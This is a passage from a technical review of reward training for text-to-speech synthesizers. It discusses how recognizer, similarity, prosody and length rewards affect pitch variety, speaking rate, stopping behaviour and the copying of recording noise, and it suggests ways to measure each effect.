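| DPO on human preferences, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |

GRPO lowered CER by a quarter, and the result was the lowest-rated of nine systems, behind three commercial services. An Elo gap converts directly into an expected share of votes, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. For the model before reward training against the GRPO model,

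$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(1150.1-753.7)/400}}\approx 0.91$$

so listeners should favor the untrained model about 91% of the time. Shin and colleagues also plot the distribution of log F0, which is visibly narrower after GRPO, although they give no figure for the spread.

The paper reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of votes for each pair. If the 596 votes were spread evenly, each system took part in about 130 comparisons and each pair was compared about 17 times. The gap of almost 400 points would then have a margin of error of roughly 100 points either way, which corresponds to an expected preference between 85% and 95%. The true margin is wider, because the votes come from only 27 people and 50 utterances, but chance is still very unlikely to explain the gap. The evidence for the gain in CER is weaker, because the whole improvement amounts to about ten characters if an utterance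 averages 30.

The result is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the same reward made CosyVoice 2 sound more natural to native speakers, including Koreans. The most likely explanation is the amount of training, since Shin and colleagues used 400 times as many prompts. Their starting model had also learned from real conversations, so it probably had more pitch variation to lose, and their raters judged pitch and flow specifically. They don't report how strongly a KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference model, so a shorter or more tightly constrained run might have kept the lower CER without making the speech monotone. A single-speaker model also has no reference recording from which to copy a livelier delivery, so the flattening could be milder in voice cloning.

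Shin and colleagues added SIM to the reward to try to fix the monotone. Similarity rose, but the model often failed to stop after speaking the text, which raised CER to 42.63%. Its Elo rating was still 125 points above that of plain GRPO, which means listeners would be expected to prefer it 67% of the time. Shin and colleagues conclude that similarity rewards destabilize GRPO. This is too general, since Zhong, Yang and Wang (2025) lowered the error rates of a model of the same family by training it on intelligibility and SIM, as reported in *Multi-Reward GRPO for Stable and Prosodic Single-Codebook TTS LLMs at Scale*.

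### Less variety between samples

A synthesizer can also lose variety without becoming audibly monotone. In *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) generated the same sentence several times from the same reference recording, changing only the random seed, and measured how much the versions differed. To compute their measure, DS-WED, they trimmed the silence from both ends of each recording, then used a speech model called HuBERT and a set of 50 clusters to convert the rest into a sequence of codes. The distance between two recordings is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other.

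DPO on pairs selected for intelligibility reduced the average distance, a measure of variety, in both synthesizers tested. In CosyVoice 2, it fell from 134.3 to 109.1 on LibriSpeech and from 88.0 to 71.6 on the English *Seed-TTS* test, or about 19% on both. In MaskGCT, which generates speech by filling in masked tokens, it fell by only about 3%. DPO therefore doesn't have to reduce variety much, although two systems are too few to show why the results differ.

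Part of the fall may be harmless because the codes also reflect pronunciation. A model that garbles fewer words will produce more similar samples even if its intonation varies as much as before.

### Rewards for prosody

Methods for putting prosody back into training differ in whether they reward good prosody or merely more variation. One test is whether adding random pitch movement to a flat reading would raise the reward.

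*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) rewards pitch spread by adding the standard deviation of F0 to a measure of how much the rollouts in a group differ. Excessive or random pitch movement would raise this reward. *VoiceTTA* (2026) describes a safer version, which divides the standard deviation of F0 by the mean and penalizes the difference between the output's ratio and the reference recording's. Excessive movement then lowers the reward, but random movement of the right size still receives the full reward. The target also comes from a different sentence, which may have called for a different delivery.

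Another approach, from GX-Chen and colleagues, adjusts the reward so that the optimal policy gives equal probability to every output above a quality threshold. They tested it on language models and models that design molecules. If the threshold were a WER of zero, a reading with the right words but bizarre delivery would become as likely as a good one.

**Human preferences.** Listeners can reject random pitch movement, so their choices are the most direct measure of good prosody. Shin and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO, each on 200 new pairs that people had ranked. Each round used the previous round's model as both its starting point and its reference model. Only the second round's model was rated above the original synthesizer. Its lead of 40 Elo points corresponds to an expected preference of 56% and is well within the margin of error. The paper describes the first round as a rise in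 Elo, but that round's model was rated below the starting model.

All three rounds finished more than 300 points above GRPO, which shows that training on a few hundred human choices can avoid the collapse. The experiment didn't test whether such training can reverse a collapse, because the first round started from the original model rather than the monotone one.

Replacing the listeners with an audio language model would be cheaper, but the model's ratings need checking against listeners' first. When Yang, Han and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how much the prosody of two samples differed, its ratings correlated with listeners' at only 0.27. Newer models may well do better.

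To reward pause structure, Zhong and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to mark several plausible pause patterns for each training text. For "She looked up the word in the dictionary", one pattern has a pause after "word", another adds one after "she", and a third has none. During training, Whisper supplies timestamps for each rollout, and rules convert the silences in the audio into pause symbols. The reward is 1 if the result matches any of the marked patterns and 0 otherwise. A rollout that pauses after "looked" and after "the" gets 0.

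They added this reward last, after several others. The naturalness ratings come from ten listeners, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Rewards | Chinese CER (%) | Naturalness | English WER (%) | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 3.68 | 2.97 | 3.57 |
| Intelligibility and SIM | 1.31 | 3.77 | 2.66 | 3.69 |
| + length | 1.23 | 3.81 | 2.48 | 3.75 |
| + entropy | 1.12 | 4.01 | 2.25 | 3.90 |
| + pauses | 1.10 | 4.25 | 2.12 | 4.12 |

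The pause reward gave the largest gain in naturalness, 0.24 points in Chinese and 0.22 in English. It rewards correct placement rather than variety, and because every acceptable pattern earns the same amount, it does not push the policy toward any one of them. The reward does not measure pitch, so a monotone reading with well-placed pauses earns the full amount. Zhong and colleagues did not measure F0. An exact match is also hard to achieve in a long text, and if every rollout in a group misses, the pause reward provides no guidance.

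The entropy reward discourages variation by penalizing the model when its token choices become too uncertain, yet ratings rose when this reward was added. Erratic delivery was evidently a bigger problem for the starting model than flat delivery. Rewarding more variation would probably make such a model's speech worse.

**Emotion.** Nie and colleagues trained CosyVoice 2 with a differentiable reward that covers both words and emotion. At the word level, a model estimates how pleasant, aroused and dominant the speech sounds around each word, and the reward compares these values with those of a human recording of the same sentence. The comparison uses the concordance correlation coefficient,

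$$\text{CCC}=\frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(h,s)}{\operatorname{Var}(h)+\operatorname{Var}(s)+(\bar h-\bar s)^2}$$

where h is the human sequence and s the synthetic one, Cov is their covariance, Var is the variance of each, and a bar marks a mean. A constant sequence has no covariance with anything and scores 0. Random movement scores about 0 as well. If the synthetic sequence has the right shape and the right mean but twice the spread, CCC is 2·2/(1 + 4) = 0.8. This reward therefore favors movement in the right places, in the right amount.

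When Nie and colleagues dropped the emotion rewards, WER fell from 4.02% with the full set of rewards to 3.80%, the lowest in their comparison. Emotional similarity to the human recording also fell, from 0.672 to 0.637, and the word-level CCC fell from 0.339 to 0.295. Both scores are close to the fine-tuned model's before reward training, 0.641 and 0.297. So training without the emotion rewards improved word accuracy and left expression nearly unchanged, a much milder result than the Korean collapse. Dropping the content rewards instead raised WER to 13.61% and lowered emotional similarity to 0.584, perhaps because garbled speech conveys emotion poorly.

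These emotion scores follow the design of the rewards, so they are not independent evidence. They can also differ from human ratings. In the main comparison, 18 listeners rated IndexTTS2 highest for emotion, although it had the lowest emotional similarity of the five systems.

The most specific reward targets word emphasis. In *EmphTTS*, Li, Silas and colleagues (2026) marked the words to emphasize in the text and rewarded a flow-matching synthesizer for balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of marked words that a detector classifies as stressed and the share of unmarked words that it classifies as unstressed. Stressing every word scores 0.5, the same as stressing none.

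GRPO trained only the module that sets the length of the utterance. The F1 score for emphasis on a separate detector rose from 0.67 to 0.75, while slowing down speech from a version without that module reached only 0.71. Listeners preferred the emphasis after GRPO in 43.7% of comparisons and the emphasis before it in 30.0%. The result was close to even against the version without the length module, at 35.5% to 32.5%. The method also needs text with the emphasis already marked, and most text is unmarked.

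Xiang and colleagues combined several of these ideas by training their language model with a prosody reward, which favors plausible pause timing, and a diversity reward, which discourages mechanical output. They don't report what either reward contributes on its own.

### Measuring pitch and phrasing

A developer can catch flattening early by running a few measurements on every checkpoint and comparing the results with those for the model before reward training and for real recordings. The comparisons are useful when the sentences and sampling temperature are the same.

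**Spread within an utterance.** One measure of spread is the standard deviation of F0 across voiced frames, with F0 converted to semitones relative to the speaker's median, 12·log₂(F0/median). Semitones are easier to compare between voices than hertz. A rise from 100 to 120 Hz in a low voice and one from 200 to 240 Hz in a higher voice are both 3.2 semitones. The ratio in *VoiceTTA*, standard deviation over mean, measures nearly the same thing, and a ratio of 0.2 is roughly 3.5 semitones. Pitch trackers sometimes report half or double the true value, an error of 12 semitones, so the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles is a safer summary than the standard deviation.

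**Spread across utterances.** A model can vary its pitch within each sentence and still give every sentence the same tune. Pitch variance over a test set is the average variance within utterances plus the variance of the utterances' mean pitches, so a single histogram of F0 can't separate the two. For voice cloning, the developer should calculate both parts for one reference speaker at a time, or differences between speakers will hide a drop in variation. Neither part measures the shape of the pitch contours, so to check for a repeated tune, the developer can stretch the contours of different sentences to the same length and correlate them. If the average correlation rises during training, the contours are becoming more alike.

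Five samples per prompt, the number used by Yang, Han and colleagues, are enough to measure variation between repeated samples by comparing pairs. They found that DS-WED had a correlation of 0.77 with listeners' ratings of prosodic difference, compared with 0.30 for the usual measure, the root-mean-square difference in log F0. They validated DS-WED only on English. Discarding samples with transcription errors makes it more reliable, because garbled words then don't count as variety. Dividing the score by the number of codes also helps, because it keeps a slower model from scoring higher simply because its recordings are longer.

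A high DS-WED score doesn't show that prosody is good. When Yang, Han and colleagues randomly varied the duration of F5-TTS's output by up to 20% either way, its score rose by 27% to 29%, though the change did nothing to make the delivery more appropriate. The measure is most useful for detecting a sudden drop in variation, and listeners still have to judge whether the remaining variation suits the sentences.

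**Pause placement.** Word timestamps from a recognizer or aligner show where the silences fall, so the developer can separately count pauses at phrase boundaries, pauses inside phrases, and boundaries where human readers usually pause but the model doesn't. The total number of pauses is not enough, because a model can keep the same total and put the pauses in the wrong places. Pause patterns marked by a language model, like those of Zhong and colleagues, can serve as the standard if they were not part of the reward.

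## Slow, over-articulated and unending speech

A recognizer reward can change the timing and clarity of speech as well as its melody. A synthesizer may speak too slowly, continue after the last word, or stop before reaching it. It may also over-articulate, pronouncing every vowel and consonant in full where the reference speaker would run them together. These four symptoms have different causes and need different remedies, but developers often track only the average output length, which can stay the same while some outputs run too long and others stop early.

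### Why slow, clear speech can lower WER

In ordinary speech, people shorten unstressed vowels, drop consonants and blend neighboring words. The "at" in "at nine" may have hardly any vowel and no audible *t*, so a recognizer has to infer the word from context. A synthesizer that pronounces the word in full gives the recognizer more acoustic evidence. Slower speech can also help. Whisper's encoder produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, so a word that lasts 60 milliseconds at normal speed spans three vectors, and six at half speed.

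*Seed-TTS* is the best-known source for the claim that reward training makes speech slower and clearer but less natural. The paper reports this effect, links it to the "standardized" delivery of low-WER speech in general, and concludes that the trade-off needs careful tuning. It gives no speaking rates or acoustic measurements. The version that listeners preferred to the original may have been tuned to avoid the problem, but the paper doesn't say so.

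Another experiment by the same team casts some doubt on slowness as the main cause. They regenerated English test recordings at different total lengths, using a diffusion version of their synthesizer. WER was 2.0% to 2.2% at settings from 0.7 to 1.0, and 2.6% to 3.1% at settings from 1.1 to 1.3. The text defines the setting as a multiplier on duration, which makes 1.3 slow, but according to the figure's caption, high settings are fast. On either reading, slowing down gained little, because slow speech had about the same WER as speech at the original pace or a higher one. The test sentences had few errors to begin with, so slowing might still help on harder text.

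Very slow speech can be harder to transcribe. *VoXtream2* (2026) describes a synthesizer with an adjustable speaking rate. Its WER rose substantially when the target was one syllable per second, far slower than normal speech, though some of the errors may have come from the synthesizer rather than the speech recognizer.

Slowing down can also improve speech, so developers shouldn't assume that every local slowdown is a fault. Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, varied the speech rate just before a vowel that listeners had to identify. A particular pattern of rate changes helped second-language listeners, and native listeners also relied on it when the acoustics were poor. Listeners often didn't notice the changes, so developers can't count on listeners to report a slowdown.

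### Rewarding lengths near the group's median

*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, a 2025 study from Alibaba, tries to prevent slowing directly. The researchers state that synthesizers tend to slow down under a recognizer reward, though they cite no measurements. They add a second reward for each rollout,

$$R_i=-\left|\frac{L_i-L_{\text{med}}}{L_{\text{med}}}\right|$$

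where Lᵢ is the rollout's length in speech tokens and L_med is the median length in its group. If the median is 125 tokens, a rollout of 150 tokens gets −0.2, and so does one of 100.

CosyVoice 2 was trained on Chinese and English texts with GRPO, with DiffRO, and with the two combined. The filtered combination applies DiffRO's gradient only to rollouts with a positive GRPO advantage.

| Method | Rewards | Chinese WER (%) | Chinese SIM | English WER (%) | English SIM |
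|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | None | 4.280 | 77.64 | 6.074 | 70.87 |
| DiffRO | Recognition | 3.418 | 77.00 | 5.690 | 70.01 |
| GRPO | Recognition | 3.710 | 77.26 | 5.974 | 70.26 |
| Both, unfiltered | Recognition | 3.782 | 77.04 | 6.239 | 70.13 |
| Both, filtered | Recognition | 3.381 | 76.73 | 5.401 | 69.97 |
| Both, filtered | + length | 3.330 | 77.37 | 5.279 | 70.41 |
| Both, filtered | + length and diversity | 3.414 | 77.11 | 5.579 | 70.05 |

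The version with the length reward made the fewest errors, but most of the improvement came from the other parts of the recipe. WER fell by 0.95 points in Chinese and 0.80 in English, of which the length reward contributed 0.05 and 0.12. The length reward helped speaker similarity more, recovering about 70% of the loss in Chinese and half of it in English, possibly because slower speech had made the output less like the reference speaker. The study doesn't report variation between runs, so differences this small could be noise.

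The researchers say the length reward keeps speech from slowing down, but they report no speaking rates with or without it. The diversity reward, which favors varied tokens and pitch, raised WER in both languages. The researchers say the version trained with this reward still did best in a subjective evaluation, but they don't give scores or the number of listeners.

A median-length reward cannot stop a whole group from slowing down together. If every rollout becomes 20% longer, the median does too, and every length reward stays the same. If the median rises by 1% every 100 updates, the speech is 16% longer after 1,500 updates, but a rollout at the median still gets the highest possible length reward, zero. The reward slows this drift, because a rollout 2% longer than the median loses 0.02 and has to gain more than that from better recognition. But it also penalizes harmless variation in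 timing.

A fixed target length would close this gap. *DuraS2ST* (2026), on speech translation, describes a reward based on the relative difference between the output's length and a target length. The reward changes mostly as the difference goes from 5% to 15%, and levels off beyond that. For voice cloning, the target could be the median length of the reference model's outputs for the same prompt, computed once before training. It could also be the number of syllables in the text divided by the speaking rate of the reference recording.

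Capping the length penalty also prevents one runaway rollout from weakening the penalty for wrong words in the rest of its group. Under the Alibaba formula, a rollout of 1,000 tokens in a group with a median of 125 gets −7. If the developer adds this to the recognition reward and the other seven rollouts are close to the median, the group's standard deviation rises to about 2.3. A wrong word that reduces another rollout's reward by 0.1 then lowers its advantage by only about 0.04.

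### Outputs that run on

A token model ends an utterance by sampling a stop token. If it doesn't stop in time and adds words, they count as insertions and raise WER. But a recognizer may omit trailing silence, breathing or a drawn-out vowel from its transcript, and WER then doesn't penalize them.

The Alibaba researchers found that some of their rollouts repeated tokens and never reached a stop token. Applying DiffRO to these rollouts damaged the model, which is why the unfiltered combination did worse than the original synthesizer in English. All the methods improved on the original during the first 1,000 steps, but after about 1,500, plain GRPO and the unfiltered combination deteriorated rapidly, even with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Shin and colleagues added a similarity reward to a Korean model, and outputs that failed to stop ruined that model too.

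The most detailed evidence on length comes from Japanese. Most kanji, the characters that Japanese borrowed from Chinese, have several readings. The character 人 is *hito* on its own but *jin* in 日本人, "Japanese person". When a synthesizer picks the wrong reading, a speech recognizer may still identify the intended word and write the correct character. In *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore used a version of Whisper that writes kana, a script that spells out the sounds. They trained a model using GRPO with the reward 1 − tanh(3·CER), where CER is the character error rate of the kana transcript against the correct reading. They trained a second model with the same reward computed from ordinary Japanese text.

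| Model | Kanji-reading errors, kana Whisper (%) | Kanji-reading errors, held-out recognizer (%) | Ordinary CER (%) | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.77 | 16.69 | 6.08 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary CER reward | 9.65 | 14.78 | 4.10 | 0.971 |
| Kana reward | 7.17 | 11.52 | 4.15 | 0.985 |

The kana reward produced 26% fewer reading errors than the ordinary reward, and 22% fewer according to a recognizer not used in training. Ordinary CER was nearly the same for both, so it would not have shown this improvement.

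Both models were trained with a KL coefficient of 0.04. Without the KL penalty, the kana reward more than doubled the average rollout length within a few thousand steps, while the ordinary reward changed it only moderately. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference. GRPO's division by utterance length, which weakens the correction of long outputs, can't be the cause, because they used a variant without that division.

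They also don't say whether the speech became slower or failed to stop. Suppose a normal output has 125 tokens and one that fails to stop reaches their limit of 750. If a fifth of the outputs fail to stop, the average length doubles without any change in speaking rate.

With the KL penalty, the trained models' outputs were on average slightly shorter than the original model's. This is the best measurement of how a recognizer reward affects length, but it could have missed a slowdown of a few percent, because the ratio of trained to original length varied by about 0.07 between random seeds. Still, a recognizer reward evidently doesn't have to make speech much slower, at least when the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

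### Outputs that break off

Stopping early normally lowers the reward, since leaving out the last two words of a ten-word sentence adds 0.2 to WER. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, encountered early stopping with a reward that uses no recognizer. They had noticed that CosyVoice 2 makes more errors on sentences where its token probabilities are more spread out, so their method, GOAT, trains it to concentrate probability on utterances that were already likely under the original model. The reward is p^(1/T), where p is the original model's probability for the token sequence and T is below 1.

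On the hard *Seed-TTS* sentences, GOAT lowered CER from 13.72% to 6.61% with plain sampling, and from 8.16% to 6.28% with CosyVoice 2's usual sampling method. In some runs, however, the outputs abruptly became shorter and stopped before the end of the text.

A likely reason is that p is a product over tokens, so every extra token makes it smaller. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.3. A complete utterance of 125 tokens then has a log-probability of about −150. An utterance that breaks off after 60 tokens, where the probability of stopping is one in a million, has a log-probability of about −86 and therefore a much higher reward. The original model rarely produces truncated utterances because complete ones are far more numerous and together hold most of the probability. Sharpening with 1/T weakens the advantage of numbers.

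Liu and colleagues limited the problem by lowering T gradually from 1 to 0.825 and using a small learning rate that rose briefly and then decayed. Truncation returned early when they raised the peak learning rate fivefold, stretched the decay to 3,500 steps or lowered T further. Starting at 0.825 looked more stable than the gradual schedule, but English WER ended at 2.75% instead of 2.16%. Lowering T gradually therefore seems to have helped accuracy more than it prevented truncation.

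Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes the reward for being short, but *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026), on speech editing, warns that such a reward can favor silence or repetition, which are easy to predict. If the 125-token utterance gains 25 tokens of silence with a probability of 0.95 each, its average log-probability rises from −1.20 to −1.01. The paper adds 1 − WER to the reward to keep the words correct, though this may not penalize silence at the end. The recognizer likelihoods described earlier don't favor short outputs in the same way, because they sum over the tokens of the text, whose number is fixed.

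### Training the length itself

Flow-matching synthesizers have no stop token, and a badly chosen length makes them rush or stretch the words. In *DMOSpeech 2*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used speaker-similarity and word-error-rate rewards to train the duration predictor, the module that sets the length.

Their predictor reads the text and the reference recording and gives a probability for each of 300 possible lengths, from a tenth of a second to 30 seconds. For every prompt, training proceeds as follows:

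1. The predictor samples 16 lengths.
2. A four-step synthesizer, which stays frozen, generates the sentence at each length.
3. Each output gets a reward equal to the recognizer's log-likelihood for the text plus three times the speaker cosine.
4. GRPO makes the lengths with above-average rewards more probable, with a KL coefficient of 0.04.

The policy controls only length, so this is an unusually clean test of how the two scores affect speaking rate. An appendix to the earlier version of the paper, *DMOSpeech 2* (2025), compares several ways of choosing the length on the English *Seed-TTS* test.

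| Source of the length | WER (%) | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor before reward training | 3.750 | 0.672 |
| Rule based on the reference speaker's rate | 2.028 | 0.682 |
| Length of the real recording | 1.821 | 0.697 |
| Predictor after reward training | 1.752 | 0.698 |
| Best of eight sampled lengths | 1.723 | 0.724 |

The evaluation used a different recognizer and encoder from those in the reward. Listeners also preferred the trained version to the untrained one for both naturalness and similarity, in English and in Chinese, so reward training evidently fixed a bad predictor.

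But neither version of the paper reports average lengths or speaking rates, so the results don't show whether the trained predictor chose slower speech. Its lengths gave a WER 0.07 points lower than the lengths of the real recordings did, which would fit a small slowdown. That difference is only about eight words on the whole test set, if its 1,088 sentences average ten words each, and could easily have another cause, including chance.

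The rule based on the reference speaker's rate achieved 86% of the fall in WER without training. It is also designed to match the speaker's own pace, which makes it a useful baseline. Anyone with the predictor could find out whether it slows speech by comparing the lengths it predicts with the rule's, before generating any audio.

In Li and colleagues' study, training for more than about 1,500 steps worsened both WER and similarity. They chose that stopping point using part of the English test set, which may have slightly inflated the English results. Results in the Alibaba study began to worsen at about the same number of steps, but this is probably a coincidence. Zhu and colleagues' ordinary-CER model performed best after 18,000 steps.

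The four-step synthesizer had also lost variety in rhythm and pitch during distillation. Its pitch variation was 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the original model. Using the original model for the early steps, which largely determine timing and intonation, raised this to 0.59. Chinese listeners found the result clearly more natural, while English listeners heard no significant difference.

### Measuring rate, articulation and stopping

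Comparing speaking rate with articulation rate distinguishes slow speaking from long pauses. Speaking rate is the number of syllables divided by the total duration, and articulation rate is the same number divided by the duration without pauses. The sentence about the ferry has 13 syllables. If it takes 3.6 seconds, including 0.6 seconds of pauses, the speaking rate is 3.6 syllables per second, the articulation rate is 4.3 and pauses take up 17% of the time. If it takes 4.3 seconds after training, including 1.3 seconds of pauses, the speaking rate falls to 3.0 and the pause share rises to 30%, but the articulation rate is still 4.3 because the model has added only silence.

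These figures are reliable only for outputs with correct transcripts, because counting syllables that the model skipped makes its speech seem faster than it is. Silence before the first word and after the last should be measured separately. The method in *VoXtream2* can find slowdowns within an utterance. It aligns the speech sounds with the audio and counts syllables per second in a sliding three-second window.

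The outputs should be compared with the reference recordings as well as with the model before reward training, because a model can keep the right average speaking rate while giving everyone the same pace. For example, if two reference speakers talk at 3 and 6 syllables per second and both clones talk at 4.5, the average hasn't changed. In a plot of each output's rate against its reference's rate, this flattening appears as a slope that falls toward zero. Fast speakers deserve particular attention. Du and colleagues ran their DPO experiment on a fast speaker but didn't report the speaking rate, so some of the fall in WER could have come from slower speech.

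Over-articulation shows up in the vowels. Each vowel has characteristic resonances, called formants, and the first two, F₁ and F₂, largely determine which vowel a listener hears. In casual speech the formants of different vowels move closer together, and in very clear speech they move apart. With V vowels measured at their midpoints, the average distance from the center is

$$D=\frac1V\sum_{v=1}^{V}\sqrt{\left(\log F_{1,v}-\overline{\log F_1}\right)^2+\left(\log F_{2,v}-\overline{\log F_2}\right)^2}$$

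where a bar marks the mean over all the vowels. The logarithms cancel any change that multiplies all the formants by the same factor, as a shorter vocal tract roughly does. The comparison should use the same sentences and reference speakers before and after training, since different words contain different vowels. Longer vowels also tend to be more distinct, so a rise in D alongside a fall in articulation rate may be a result of slowing. Comparing vowels of similar duration separates the two. A second sign is that unstressed vowels become nearly as long as stressed ones.

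None of the reward-training studies in this section reports a measurement like this. *Seed-TTS* describes clearer pronunciation as an observation, and elsewhere over-articulation is only inferred from low error rates. A low error rate can't establish over-articulation, because a model that had only stopped garbling words would score just as well.

Developers of token models can easily measure failure to stop as the share of outputs that reach the length limit without a stop token. They can find early endings by looking for transcripts that lack the last word or two of the text, then listening to those outputs, since the recognizer may have missed a quiet ending. Both failures are rare in a good model, so the test needs many prompts. If none of 300 outputs fails, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The averages also need to include the failed outputs. Zhu and colleagues excluded outputs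 whose transcripts repeated one character five or more times, which affected fewer than 0.1% of their samples. If a model had begun to draw out its vowels, the same rule could remove the outputs that reveal the problem.

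## Copying the recording instead of the voice

Suppose a user clones a voice from ten seconds of speech recorded on a phone in a kitchen. The recording also contains the hum of a refrigerator, the echo of hard walls and the effects of the phone's compression. A clone that reproduces these along with the voice may get a higher SIM than an equally good clone without them, because the speaker encoder computes its vector from the whole signal.

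The usual similarity reward does nothing to prevent this copying. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* and SwanVoice both score each rollout against the recording that the synthesizer receives as its reference. JoyAI-Voice 2.0 also generates the new sentence as a continuation of that recording, and the most likely continuation of a recording made in a kitchen includes the same background noise. Li and colleagues reward SwanVoice only for correct phones and similarity, so no term directly rewards leaving the noise out. In a hybrid such as CosyVoice 3.0, copying would mostly happen in the flow-matching stage, which receives the reference recording's spectrogram.

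Users sometimes want the model to copy the channel, for example when replacing one line in an existing recording. But a copied channel shouldn't count as a closer match to the voice.

### How far a channel change moves the cosine

Reward training has typically raised SIM by 0.02 to 0.05, as it did for F5R-TTS and GROW. If a change of channel alone can raise SIM that much, the channel could account for the entire gain.

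*Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* (Stan, 2023) compared six encoders on 46 speakers who read the same prompts, 18 in a professional studio and 28 at home. The table gives the average cosine similarity between embeddings of recordings by the same speaker.

| Encoder | Studio | Home | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyannote | 0.589 | 0.531 | 0.058 |
| SpeechBrain ECAPA-TDNN | 0.686 | 0.610 | 0.076 |
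| Clova AI | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.036 |
| NeMo TitaNet | 0.750 | 0.672 | 0.078 |
| NeMo SpeakerNet | 0.693 | 0.623 | 0.070 |
| NeMo ECAPA-TDNN | 0.696 | 0.635 | 0.061 |

Five of the six differences are larger than 0.05. However, the studio and home groups contain different people, so some of the gap may come from the speakers. The table also compares home recordings with each other, not with studio recordings of the same person. Stan found better evidence by plotting each speaker's vectors, which clustered by recording session, especially for the home recordings. The sessions differed in background noise and microphone distance, but also in speaking rhythm and vocal effort.

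A simple classifier could also tell studio from home recordings using the vectors alone, with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.95. This evidence is limited because the classifier could have inferred the condition from the speaker's identity. Each speaker recorded in only one of the two conditions, and the random split put every speaker in both the training and test data.

Carbonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each recording with an altered copy of itself. They report error rates instead of cosines, and a rate of 50% means the alteration had no effect. With white noise 20 decibels below the speech, WavLM-large was the least affected of the seven encoders, with an error rate of 38%. With noise as loud as the speech, the rate was 10% for WavLM-large and lower for the others.

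The 38% can be roughly converted to the same scale as the training gains. If both sets of cosines are normally distributed with equal spread, the 38% corresponds to a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) gives quartiles of 0.57 and 0.76 for pairs of real recordings by the same speaker, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. The spread within a single speaker is probably smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.14, the shift would be 0.04 to 0.09, so moderate noise could plausibly change SIM as much as reward training does.

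The recording's tone matters too. Carbonneau and colleagues applied a filter that cuts the high frequencies, which doesn't change who a listener hears, and the error rate for WavLM-large fell to 32%. They then matched the filtered recordings' average spectrum to that of the originals. This brought the error rates for six encoders back to 49% or 50%, but the rate for WavLM-large rose only to 45%.

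*Self-Supervised Speech Quality Assessment (S3QA)*, a 2025 paper on predicting audio quality, measured a similar sensitivity in WavLM's general speech features, which such encoders build on. Background noise raised the average distance to the clean recording from 0.24 to 0.57, and reverberation raised it from 0.25 to 0.38. These distances are between general speech features rather than speaker vectors, so they can't be compared directly with SIM.

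A shared channel can also make different people look alike. Heo, Nam and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Session Variability*, trained a small network to extract information about the recording session from speaker vectors, without changing the encoder. They then corrected each score,

$$\text{score}=s_{\text{speaker}}-w\,s_{\text{session}}$$

where the two similarities come from the speaker and session vectors and w is a weight. On a test that mixed telephone speech with YouTube clips, this lowered one encoder's error rate from 6.90% to 5.84%, and a classifier that used both similarities lowered it to 4.22%. An encoder whose training data included telephone speech improved only from 3.48% to 3.34%, even with the classifier.

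Other studies disagree about how much channel information the vectors hold. *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022) reports that classifiers identified the acoustic scene from speaker vectors less than 40% of the time. It calls this information limited, but whether 40% is low depends on the number of scenes. *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations* (2020) reports that separating identity from other factors made microphones and noise types harder to predict, but classifiers could still identify the room.

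Measuring speaker similarity with a held-out encoder instead of the training encoder isn't enough to rule out channel copying. Noise affected all seven encoders that Carbonneau and colleagues tested, so copying the recording channel could raise the similarity scores from both encoders.

### Is there evidence of copying in training?

No published experiment appears to have measured whether a similarity reward increases channel copying. The hazard is inferred from how the encoders behave.

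Even if a trained model clearly copied the channel, the reward might not be the cause. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, *Seed-TTS* clones had a higher SIM than real recordings of the same speakers, even without reward training. Some of that excess may be channel copying learned in pretraining, so a developer has to measure the model both before and after reward training.

There is also some evidence that a similarity reward makes speech cleaner. GROW's WER fell when SIM was the only reward, and more noise in the output would probably have raised it. But if most of the reference recordings were clean, copying their channel would also have produced cleaner speech, so the result is reassuring about clean references but is little evidence about noisy ones.

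Noisy references are more worrying. Carbonneau and colleagues note that cloned speech often sounds cleaner than the recordings users make on consumer equipment. A similarity reward could then favor rollouts that reproduce some of the noise in the reference.

GRPO can reinforce copying of the recording's noise only if some rollouts contain more of that noise than others, which depends on the earlier training. *TTS-1 Technical Report* describes pretraining on about a million hours of raw audio, with another 30,000 hours of non-speech sounds. The developers then removed the 20% of speech samples with the lowest predicted audio quality from the fine-tuning data and fine-tuned the model on the rest. This filtering should make noisy rollouts rarer and leave the similarity reward less noise to reinforce.

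### Noisy references and quality rewards

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 synthesizers with degraded reference recordings in *RVCBench*, a benchmark of robustness in voice cloning. They added ten kinds of everyday noise, such as cafeteria or car noise. About half the synthesizers showed no significant change in WER, but many produced speech whose spectrum was further from the real speaker's. When they added a second voice instead, speaker similarity and naturalness fell for every synthesizer as that voice became louder.

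The spectrum of a synthesizer's output can drift because the model reproduces noise from the reference or because it extracts the voice less accurately. The benchmark doesn't separate these causes, and it doesn't compare models before and after reward training. It does show that tests with clean references only partly predict how a voice cloner will perform.

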